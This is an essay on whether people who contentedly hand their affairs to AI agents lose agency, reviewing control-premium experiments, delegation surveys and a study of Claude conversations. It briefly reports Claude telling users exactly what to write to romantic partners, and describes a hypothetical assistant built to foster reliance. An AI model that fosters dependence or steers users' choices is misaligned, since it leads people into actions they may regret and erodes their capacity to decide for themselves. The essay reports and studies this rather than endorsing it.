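# Adaptive Preferences and the Declining Wish for Agency When AI Handles People's Affairs

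## Handing one's affairs to AI and no longer minding

AI delegation means letting an AI system choose or act for a person on matters the person could otherwise have handled. People have long left their taxes to accountants and their calendars to secretaries, and software has paid standing bills for decades. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal, can handle a wider range of tasks. One system can book a trip, answer a landlord, cancel a subscription and negotiate a price. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, uses the term "background delegation" for such arrangements, in which the system works continuously and the person checks on it occasionally.

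Some people who hand most of their affairs to AI may become contented delegators, meaning that they get good results and no longer want to handle those affairs themselves. Better software or results cannot settle whether they have lost anything. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about the closely related problem of adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by the options a person has or believes they have. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

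### The parts of a task

A person who hands over a task may give away some parts of it and keep others. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), an economics paper that set out to explain how large companies survive, divides a decision into four steps: initiating it by drawing up proposals, ratifying one of them, implementing it, and monitoring how well the people in charge performed. The same people usually initiate and implement. Fama and Jensen argued that where those people do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, the organization keeps them in check by giving ratification and monitoring to others.

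A private person needs two more parts. Fama and Jensen could more or less take a company's aim as given, since its managers work for the owners' benefit, but a person has to work out what she wants. She also needs a way to end the arrangement. Drawing up proposals and settling on one can count together as choosing, since a person planning for herself usually does both at once. That leaves five parts, which a summer holiday illustrates well enough.

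| Part of the task | In planning a holiday |
|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Deciding to go away at all, and whether to rest or to see family |
| Choosing | Looking up what is on offer, then picking the place, the dates and the price |
| Carrying out | Booking, paying, filling in forms |
| Supervising | Checking the bookings against what she wanted, and noticing mistakes |
| Authority to take it back | Being free to dismiss the agent and plan the next trip herself |

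Most people who use an agent think they are giving away only the third part, but in practice they also give away some of the choosing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people give agents vague instructions in ordinary language, and so hand over considerable authority over how the agent does the task. Someone who asks for "somewhere warm, not too expensive" has left most of the choice open, and asking her to approve the result restores less of it than one might expect. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority over a choice that a person still signs off.

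A person's official role is only a rough guide to how much control she has kept. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. People who are content to delegate are usually approvers or observers. Many people want a larger role than that, at least for now. In a survey of 289 American adults, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found that respondents often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say.

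The last row of the table, whether the person can revoke the arrangement, is the easiest to overlook because it makes no difference on an ordinary day. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do for a person, which she creates by her own act of authorization and can revoke. Even a thermostat setting counts as a minimal mandate, since whoever set it can change or clear it at will. Revoking a mandate is different from undoing what an agent did under it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes a sent email as irreversible, but a person who regrets the email can still dismiss the agent that sent it. Conversely, every booking an agent makes may be refundable, yet the person may lack the skill to make one herself after dismissing the agent. Mateescu addresses this by requiring that delegation preserve people's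 practical capacities for supervision and judgment, in addition to requiring authorization, limits on scope, intelligible oversight and a chance to contest what the system does.

### Agency, and how much people want it

Agency here means setting one's own aims, making one's own choices and acting on them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as a capacity that comes in degrees along seven dimensions. An agent represents its surroundings and options, has goals, assigns expected value to the options, selects among them, plans and monitors itself, learns when results differ from expectations, and does all this with some independence from outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light has a little of this capacity, and an adult human has a great deal. They note that people still supply most of the goals of current AI agents, as a passenger gives a driverless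 car its destination. When a person lets the system propose her aims as well, it begins to supply goals to her.

A person can have an ability without using it, like a good cook who eats out all year. But having an ability and using it are connected over time. Chai and Railton's reason is that acting on an expectation also tests it, since the result may prove it wrong. Someone who no longer acts on her own judgment gets fewer of these corrections, however sound her judgment was when she stopped.

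Demand for agency is how much a person would give up to decide or act for themselves. If an AI agent can find a woman a flight, but she would pay up to $30 more to pick it herself, her demand for agency over that flight is $30. Her demand over other matters may be much higher. Wheeler and colleagues open with an invented character, Maya, who taps to approve an agent's reply to her landlord and the cheaper flight it found, but hesitates when it offers to write up her therapy journal and adjust her blood-pressure medication.

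Whether people delegate is therefore a poor measure of how much they want to decide for themselves. A woman who would pay up to $200 to choose her own flight would still delegate if the agent's flight were $300 cheaper, and an observer could not tell her from someone who did not care. People's demand for agency also need not match their ability. A retired bookkeeper may gladly pay a stranger to do her taxes, while a nineteen-year-old who cannot keep a budget may fight hard to control his own money. A contented delegator is someone whose demand for agency has fallen close to zero across most of life, or was always that low, however much ability they still have.

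### The argument that nothing is lost

The case for leaving people alone when they are content to let AI handle their affairs is that those affairs go at least as well as they would have otherwise, nobody forced them into the arrangement, and nobody stops them from leaving it. Anyone who insists that they are worse off has to identify a harm other than bad results, unhappiness or coercion.

Ordinary life offers a good deal of support for this. Most shareholders in large companies play no part in running them, and few people think a shareholder who is happy with this has lost anything. Delegating to AI can also bring benefits. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), which is mostly about risks, grants that AI advice can improve poor decisions, give people expertise they could not afford, and show them options they would not otherwise have considered. Driving is perhaps the clearest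 example. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) reports insurance data showing 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. Someone who gives up driving for such a car and never misses it seems much better off.

Contented delegators also do not clearly fit experts' description of the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, defines loss of human agency and autonomy partly by its possible results: people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become cognitively enfeebled. Contented delegators do not feel disempowered, and their defenders dispute whether the other two descriptions fit them.

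But the argument rests on the unstated premise that delegation could leave a person worse off only through bad results, unhappiness or coercion. The shareholder comparison makes this premise look more plausible than it is, because a shareholder who hands over the running of a company still runs her own life.

### Contentment as evidence and contentment as a part of well-being

There are two ways to resist the argument without disputing the facts, and writers on AI often confuse them. The first is to say that contentment may be poor evidence of how well a life is going. It is normally a decent sign, but its value as evidence depends on what produced it. Suppose nine in ten heavy users of an assistant end up content when delegation is good for them, and nine in ten also end up content when it is bad for them. An observer who learns that one of these users is content then knows no more than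 before about whether delegation is good for her.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that some people who rely heavily on AI will come to experience their dependence as a preference rather than a deficit, an end state it calls preference inversion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the related worry that AI systems may help produce the preferences they then satisfy. Preference inversion is a model's prediction, so it cannot show that any particular contented person is in that state. Even where the worry is justified, it only removes a reason for thinking that the person's life is going well, without establishing that it is going badly.

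The other reply is that the contentment is real but not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry calls something a "constituent of well-being" if it is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting other goods. Contentment may be only one of several constituents. If running one's own life is another, a delegator can be as happy as she seems and still lack something. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* likewise argues that a life in which someone else made all the right choices might be pleasant, even enviable, without being one's own in the sense that matters. Defenders of the contented delegator will answer that this assumes what it needs to prove, and they have a point, because the claim needs a theory of well-being to support it.

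Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfillment of a person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people and are not merely pleasure or fulfilled desire. Some of these theorists include autonomy. A hedonist can doubt whether someone who hands her affairs to AI and calls herself content really enjoys her life. Once convinced that she does, the hedonist has no further objection, but an objective-list theorist who includes autonomy can still object.

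Krook's essay expresses the worry vividly and contains both replies. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that acts in humanity's best interests. People let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because deciding for themselves would bring worse results. Krook calls them "happy slaves", after the claim by defenders of slavery in the American South that enslaved people were content and so did not need freedom. The essay cites Frederick Douglass against that claim. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that the happiness of people deprived of freedom is not real, and that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy.

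The conclusion about unreal happiness does not easily carry over to people who are content to delegate their affairs to AI. Douglass was correcting onlookers who mistook singing for joy, and the singing was very poor evidence of contentment because the singers could not safely say what they felt. Contented delegators can say how they feel, and nobody punishes them for complaining. Krook's other comparison, with conservatorship (a court order that puts one person's affairs in the hands of another), has a similar weakness. Britney Spears spent thirteen years under one and told a Los Angeles court in 2021 that she wanted her life back. Her case shows what it is like to lose control while still wanting it, but contented delegators, by definition, no longer want it.

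The claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy would survive these objections, since it applies even if the happiness is real. But Krook introduces it as an assumption, and it is very strong. Taken literally, it means that no gain in health or safety, however large, could justify giving up one's autonomy. It would be enough to claim that autonomy is one good among others, and that losing it is still a loss even when the exchange is worth making. On that view, someone who is content to delegate could have chosen sensibly and still have lost something of value.

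### Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev

Four invented people help show what someone might lose by delegating in this way. Each has an AI system that looks after money, paperwork, appointments and travel, and settles most questions about work and home. Their affairs go equally well and they are equally content, but they differ in how they came to delegate and in what they could still do for themselves. Real people would seldom match so closely, and a system like the one used by Carla, one of the four, might well put its makers' interests ahead of hers. The results are held equal here so that such differences don't settle the question in advance.

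Ana managed her own affairs for years and was good at it. She tried letting an AI handle them, compared that with her old way, and chose to continue. Once a year she reviews what the system has done and asks herself whether she still wants the arrangement. So far she has always said yes, and she could take everything back if she said no.

Ben handed his bills to an AI during a busy month, then his insurance, then planning his holidays. Each step was too small to think about, so he never decided whether to hand over all of it. He is now out of practice at making these decisions. When friends ask whether he misses any of it, he says he never liked deciding, though he did not say so when he was doing it.

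Carla also used to run her own life. The company behind her system designed it to encourage reliance, and she came to rely on it more and more. She does not think she was steered. If asked, she would say that she delegates because it suits her, and her affairs are going so well that it would be hard to tell her she is wrong.

Dev grew up with a system that handled all such things, and he kept it as an adult. He has never chosen a bank, argued with a landlord or planned a week without help. He is as content as the other three, but he has no earlier life without the system to compare with this one.

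## How much people value control, and when they would rather not decide

Psychologists first measured the wish for control by asking people about themselves. In 1979 Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published the Desirability of Control scale, a questionnaire of 20 statements such as "I enjoy making my own decisions." People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Statements that express a wish for less control, such as "Others usually know what is best for me," are scored in reverse. Totals range from 20 to 140, and a person who is neutral about every statement scores 80.

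Most people score well above that. Burger and Cooper's 453 psychology students averaged 100.5. McCutcheon (2000), in *The Desirability of Control Scale*, reports an average of 102.0 for 94 adults from the Orlando area. Before these adults filled in the questionnaire, their recruiters picked out those they felt sure were high or low in the wish for control. The 30 "highs" averaged 109.5 and the 15 "lows" 90.5. So other people can spot the trait to some extent, and even those judged low in it score, on average, as mildly wanting control.

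The scale is less helpful for describing people who delegate. Burger and Cooper characterized low scorers as passive, indecisive people who may prefer others to make many of their daily decisions. Ana might well have a low score, but she is neither passive nor indecisive. The scale also combines the wish to decide for oneself with the wish to lead others, and people may have one without the other. In a second sample of 109 adults, those whom recruiters expected to seek leadership scored only 5.6 points higher than those expected to avoid it, a gap that chance could explain. Because the scale gives a single total, a person who insists on managing her own health but would gladly let someone else do her taxes may get the same score as someone who is only mildly interested in managing either.

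### Putting a price on a decision

Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, so economists have looked at how much people will give up to keep a decision. They call this amount the control premium. It measures demand for agency over one particular choice.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, analyzed the decisions of 50 people recruited through University College London. On each turn, a participant saw two colored shapes, one worth £10 and the other nothing, and tried to pick the winner. The outcomes were in fact random, so participants were right half the time and a choice was worth £5 on average. After some practice, they could hand each choice to an "advisor" they knew was a computer algorithm. They could see its accuracy and its fee.

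If the advisor is right 80 percent of the time and charges nothing, delegating is worth £8 and choosing is worth £5, so a participant who keeps the choice gives up £3. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimated that an advisor had to be worth £8.15, on average, before a participant was as likely to delegate as not. Subtracting the £5 that people could expect from their own choices leaves a premium of £3.15 for keeping the choice.

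Some of that premium came from overconfidence. Participants thought they were right about 57 percent of the time, which would make their own choices worth nearly £5.70. Once the researchers subtracted what each person believed their own choice was worth, the premium fell to £2.50. In other rounds, where a wrong choice cost £10 and a right one cost nothing, the corrected premium was £3.53. These figures are the prices at which the average person was indifferent between choosing and delegating. People actually lost less than that by delegating too seldom, about 70 pence a turn.

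Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that participants knew they were paying for control, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were right on average. That seems a little strong to me, since individuals' estimates were only loosely related to their own performance.

 The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.38, so many participants had only a rough idea of what they were giving up.

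People paid less for control when the delegate was another person and the task was a quiz. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) estimated that participants gave up an average of 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from bets to keep control. Their 2012 draft describes 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, each with a partner taking a different quiz. In the main version, participants previewed the questions from both quizzes and estimated how likely they and their partners were to get each one right. They then made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if they answered one question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. A participant who gave herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 60 percent would give up $2 in expected earnings by betting on herself.

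People differed widely around the average. Of the 84 participants whose choices the researchers could analyze individually, 69 behaved as if they put a fixed dollar value on control. By the more cautious of two methods, that value was zero for 45 of them, while 18 would pay an average of about $3 to bet on themselves and six would pay to bet on their partner. Participants were less willing to keep control when it cost them more. When their own and their partner's chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 66 percent of the time, although by their own estimates this was the better bet only 54 percent of the time. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, nearly everyone took the better bet. A preference of this size would lead people to keep a decision when a delegate is slightly better at it, but probably not when the delegate is much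 better.

Owens and colleagues also gave their participants the Desirability of Control scale, which measures how much people want control. High scorers paid no more for control on average than low scorers, and they bet on themselves less often, in 59 percent of their choices compared with 64 percent. They did overestimate their own quiz results by more. The sample was small and a quiz is a narrow test, but the result is a reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a stand-in for what someone would give up to keep control.

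Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a method that does not depend on people's guesses about their own ability. One participant, the principal, could run a project herself or delegate it to an agent. Whoever ran it chose an effort level, and higher effort cost more but raised the chance of success. The principal set the minimum effort she would accept from the agent, and she kept the project if the agent offered less. At exactly that minimum, keeping the project and delegating it should have been equally attractive to her.

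Each option was also a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues showed the principal both gambles without the project or the agent, and measured how much money she would accept in place of each. The two amounts would have been the same if she had cared only about money. On average, principals valued the gamble from delegating about 17 percent more, so they had required that much extra to give up the decision.

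### Other reasons for keeping a decision

A person may refuse to delegate because she overrates herself, because she distrusts the delegate, or because she likes or dislikes the gamble involved. The three experiments deal with these explanations differently.

| Experiment | Overconfidence | Distrust of the delegate | Attitude to gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Subtracted what people thought their own choices were worth | Showed the advisor's success rate and fee | Measured it in a separate task and adjusted for it |
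| Owens and colleagues | Compared people's bets with their own estimates | Collected estimates for the partner too | Kept the prizes at $20 or nothing, so only the odds varied |
| Bartling and colleagues | Tied the chance of success to effort, so people knew the odds | Let people set the least effort they would accept | Had the same person value both gambles |

Distrust is the hardest of these to rule out. Participants in London saw that an advisor was right 80 percent of the time, but they may not have believed it. In Delaware, some participants received extra information about their partners, including scores on an earlier quiz. In this group, the gap between how often people bet on themselves and how often their estimates favored doing so shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4. Yet individuals in the group paid more for control on average. Owens and colleagues attribute the conflict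 to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners at a cost to themselves. The group had only 26 people, so it is hard to tell which figure to believe.

A premium that remains after all these checks could still have several sources. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that people value authorship, meaning they want to have contributed to the result. Other researchers think people mainly dislike having someone else interfere. The London participants paid to keep decisions from an algorithm, which suggests that dislike of interference by other people cannot be the whole explanation. If authorship matters most, a small say may satisfy people, and some experiments have found that people accept a superior algorithm more readily when they can adjust its answer slightly.

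### When people would rather not decide

Many real choices are more tedious or painful than picking shapes or answering quiz questions, and people often try to avoid them. Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams, in *Delegating Decisions* (2018), found that people were more likely to hand a choice to someone else when they expected to regret it. Delegating also shifts some of the responsibility if things go wrong. Other experiments, including work by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), have found that some people prefer to let a random device choose, sometimes at a cost. These people are not looking for a better judge, since a random device has no expertise.

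These findings seem to conflict with the premium that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found for losses. They take it as evidence against the idea that people delegate unwelcome decisions to avoid regret. But participants in the delegation part of their experiment did not see the outcome of each choice, so they had little reason to regret any particular one. A patient choosing between two operations, by contrast, will usually find out how the one she chose turned out.

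DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, also found a difference between gains and losses. Having a choice made people more satisfied with money they gained but had no effect on how they felt about money they lost. Both results could be right, because people might pay beforehand to keep control over a loss and then get no comfort from having had it.

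The number of options may matter too. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), shoppers at a grocery store saw a display of either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for cases where having more options makes people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they chose.

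Later meta-analyses reached different conclusions. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, with wide variation between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) examined the causes of that variation and concluded that overload does occur when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they like, or they are trying to reach a decision rather than just browsing. The two analyses disagree less than they appear to, since an average of zero can include cases where extra options help and cases where they hurt. Someone choosing health insurance from 60 plans meets most of the conditions for overload, and she may be glad to have an assistant choose for her even if she would hate to have it choose her dinner. Or she may only want help comparing the plans and prefer to make the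 final decision herself.

### Control in a nursing home

Whether people want control and whether it does them good are separate questions. The best-known evidence that it does them good comes from *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), in which Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk about the residents' responsibility for their own lives, and residents could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to see a film. On another floor, the talk stressed how the staff would take care of people. Those residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff assigned the film night.

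Three weeks later, nurses who did not know what the researchers expected to find judged that 93 percent of the residents in the responsibility group had improved, while 71 percent of the comparison group had declined. Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and reported in 1977 that seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the comparison group. The difference in deaths made the study famous, but in 1978 the journal published a correction to the statistical test that weakened the result. After the correction, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold.

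The design has problems as well. Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments by floor, so other differences between the floors, such as the nurses, could have affected the results. The treatment also combined more choices with an encouraging talk and a living thing to care for.

In another 1976 experiment, Richard Schulz tried to separate the effect of control from the effects of predictability and company. Students visited residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, while others had no say but knew the schedule in advance. Both groups did better than residents who received unannounced visits or none, but those who set the schedule did no better than those who only knew it, so the benefit may have come from predictability. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) later found that both groups that had benefited declined after the visits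 stopped. A temporary gain in control or predictability may therefore leave people worse off when it ends.

People may also differ in how much control suits them. Brian O'Connor and Robert Vallerand (1994) found that nursing-home residents whose motivation was more self-directed were better adjusted in homes that offered freedom and choice, while less self-directed residents were better adjusted in homes with more constraints. This gives some support to the view that delegating suits people who are happy to do it. But the researchers did not assign people to homes at random, and they could not tell whether the less self-directed residents had always been that way or had become so after years of others deciding for them.

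### What a single measurement leaves out

Nearly all the evidence on how much people want control comes from people who had not relied on a delegate for years or lost the skill to do without one. The Delaware sessions lasted about 80 minutes, and the London participants met a new advisor on every turn. The premiums measure what people will pay when someone first offers to make a decision for them, not what they would pay after accepting such offers for a decade.

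Repeated use of the Desirability of Control scale gives only limited evidence about whether people's desire for control declines. Burger and Cooper found a correlation of 0.75 between people's scores on two occasions, and Burger (1987) treats differences in the desire for control as relatively stable. But the correlation shows only that people keep roughly the same rank, and it would be the same if everyone's score fell by 20 points. McCutcheon notes that average scores in 2000 were close to those of 1979, which is some evidence against a general decline over those two decades. However, the averages come from different people, none of whom had an AI system running their affairs.

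It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the places where researchers collected them. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* compares people in France and Japan, but only at one point in time. To detect a decline in how much people value control, researchers would have to measure the same people before they began to delegate and again years later, and compare them with similar people who kept managing their own affairs.

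Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev might all get the same low score on the questionnaire today. An old score could show whether Ben really never liked deciding. Old scores for Ana and Carla might show the same decline, so researchers would also need to know about Ana's yearly reviews and the design of Carla's system to tell the two cases apart. Dev has had the system since childhood, so he may have no earlier score showing what he wanted without it.

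## What people hand over to AI systems now

Agents that can run a whole errand, such as booking and paying for a trip, are now widely available. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) notes that all the major AI companies offer agents that act without asking for approval at each step. Much everyday use is more modest. In 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported that more than 70 percent of ChatGPT conversations were unrelated to work, and that people mostly wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing.

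### Which tasks people would give away

Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, to find out what people would hand over to an AI system if they could. Between April and July 2026, they showed each of 289 respondents one scenario from every area. Respondents imagined that an AI system could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

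| Area of life | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the averages for the areas are fairly close, but individual answers vary widely. In personal finance, 19 percent of answers were "none" and 17 percent were "the entire amount." Across all nine areas, 15 percent of answers gave the AI the entire task. A contented delegator would presumably answer this way almost every time, but the figure doesn't mean that 15 percent of people are ready to become one, because the same person might hand over all of her travel and none of her health.

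Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust in the agent had the strongest relationship with wanting more automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation when they were happy for the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for that task, or expected to save money. They wanted less when they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling, but this relationship was only about a sixth as strong as the one with trust. Privacy concerns had no clear relationship with how much automation people wanted once the model included the other factors.

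The worry about fulfillment is probably the closest thing in the survey to a wish for agency. If it really matters so much less than trust, many people who keep a task may do so mainly because they doubt the AI would do it well. They would then hand over more as agents improved, even if they valued deciding for themselves as much as before.

The relationship with past use is harder to interpret, because using AI for a task might make people want to hand over more of it, or people who already wanted to hand it over might have been the first to try. The survey can't separate these explanations because respondents were questioned only once. They were also unusually comfortable with AI: 62 percent had a positive attitude toward it, and 54 percent used chatbots at least daily. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more worried than excited about AI in everyday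 life, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives.

### Doing the work and having the final say

People who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described, in their own words, how it should do it. In about 48 percent of the usable answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task, in 66 percent they asked for help or collaboration, and in 26 percent they asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask for approval before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and conclude that people distinguish carrying out a task from having authority over it.

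The distinction makes sense, but the evidence that most people insist on it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 9 percent of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Other respondents may have taken that right for granted, since the question didn't ask about it. The survey's "collaboration" rating doesn't show how involved people want to be either, because it measured how much collaboration they thought the task would need to succeed. Someone might think an agent needs her help with a task and still wish it didn't.

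In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction more directly with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. They then said which adviser, if any, they would use for six new tasks, including handling a conflict with someone close to them and screening job applicants. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of answers when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38 percent when it would act on their behalf in the same tasks. In a separate set of questions about drafting messages that participants could check before sending, they rejected all three in 27 percent of answers.

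Some of the increase from 12 to 38 percent may come from a wish to keep the decision, but people also have reason to be more careful when nobody will catch the AI's mistakes. Personal values also seem to matter. Park and colleagues measured how strongly each participant favored one value over a competing one, such as caring for others over achievement. The third of participants with the strongest leanings turned down help with drafting 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the third with the weakest. Most answers still allowed an AI to act, but the choices were hypothetical.

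### A game where people preferred an adviser

Zhu and colleagues gave people a real choice with money at stake, in a game where three players trade colored chips. Each color is worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knows what the chips are worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, and players earn a bonus based on how much their chips have gained in value.

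The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. The same AI model powered all three, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

Afterward, 44 percent said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. Yet groups gained the most when they had access to the delegate. Groups without AI, which came from an earlier study, had averaged 54 percent of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate added about eight percentage points, while the adviser and the coach added almost nothing. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because correcting for the testing of three kinds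 of help raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.10, above the usual threshold.

Players may have given up money because they wanted to stay in control, as people did in the earlier experiments on control premiums. One player who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." But the result has several other possible explanations.

Players may not have known that the AI was any good. The fact that it outperformed people was deliberately left out of the instructions, and players who trusted AI more at the start used it more. Zhu and colleagues think a general reluctance to rely on algorithms better explains the result, because players preferred a form of help that let them override a superior system. That argument would be stronger if players had known the system was superior.

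It is also unclear whether refusing to delegate hurt individual players. The estimated benefit of delegating to individuals was small and could easily be due to chance. In games with the delegate, players who made all their own proposals did slightly better on average than those who used it. They may have been better bargainers to begin with, or they may have benefited from good offers made by other players' delegates. Either way, a player who cared only about her own bonus had no obvious reason to pick the delegate.

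Time pressure may have contributed to the difference in results. The AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider the adviser's suggestion or revise a draft after the coach's comments. Some players may also have cared about fairness. When players changed the adviser's proposals, they more often made the trades smaller, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that they were trying to keep the trades acceptable to other people.

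Players' choices during the games were also less lopsided than what they said afterward. They used the adviser for 55 percent of their proposals and the delegate for 48 percent. Most were evidently willing to hand over a move some of the time, even if they didn't want an arrangement that kept them from changing it.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

The reluctance Zhu and colleagues have in mind is called algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm once they saw it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. In 2018 they showed that letting people adjust an algorithm's answer reduces this reluctance, and the adviser in the trading game offered a similar freedom.

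Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 experiments that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

Later work suggests that both tendencies are real and that which one appears depends on the task. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2019) found that people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Xin Qin and colleagues concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to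 an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer humans.

Much of this research compares an AI with another person, so it doesn't show whether people want to run their own lives. Someone who would rather have a human accountant than an AI one doesn't necessarily want to do her own taxes. If aversion to algorithms disappeared, many people might replace a human delegate with an AI one. Logg and colleagues' comparison with people's own estimates is more relevant, although confidence in one's own judgment could explain the result as well as a wish to decide could.

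### What people ask of Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than answers to researchers' questions, analyzing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations for "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really her own, or act against her values. The scale had four levels, from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly forgiving standard for such a short scale.

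Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which accounted for around 40 percent of all use.

The risk most relevant to delegation is the risk to people's actions, which was rated severe in conversations where the user handed over many decisions and actions in different parts of life. In one group of conversations, people asked what to say to a romantic partner or someone they were dating, and Claude told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the message. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for more.

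All four invented delegators might receive a severe rating on this measure, because it depends on how much they hand over. But Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual disempowerment. They count deferring to an AI or losing a skill as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values. Ana would not count as disempowered, and neither would Ben unless his system had begun to act against what he cares about.

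The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me." The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe level of these risks received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which is unsurprising because the researchers often detected these cases through users' expressions of regret. But approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, so in those cases, at least, satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the conversation had helped them.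 Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may show a weakness in relying on people's short-term preferences, but they also say that people may have a lasting desire to defer.

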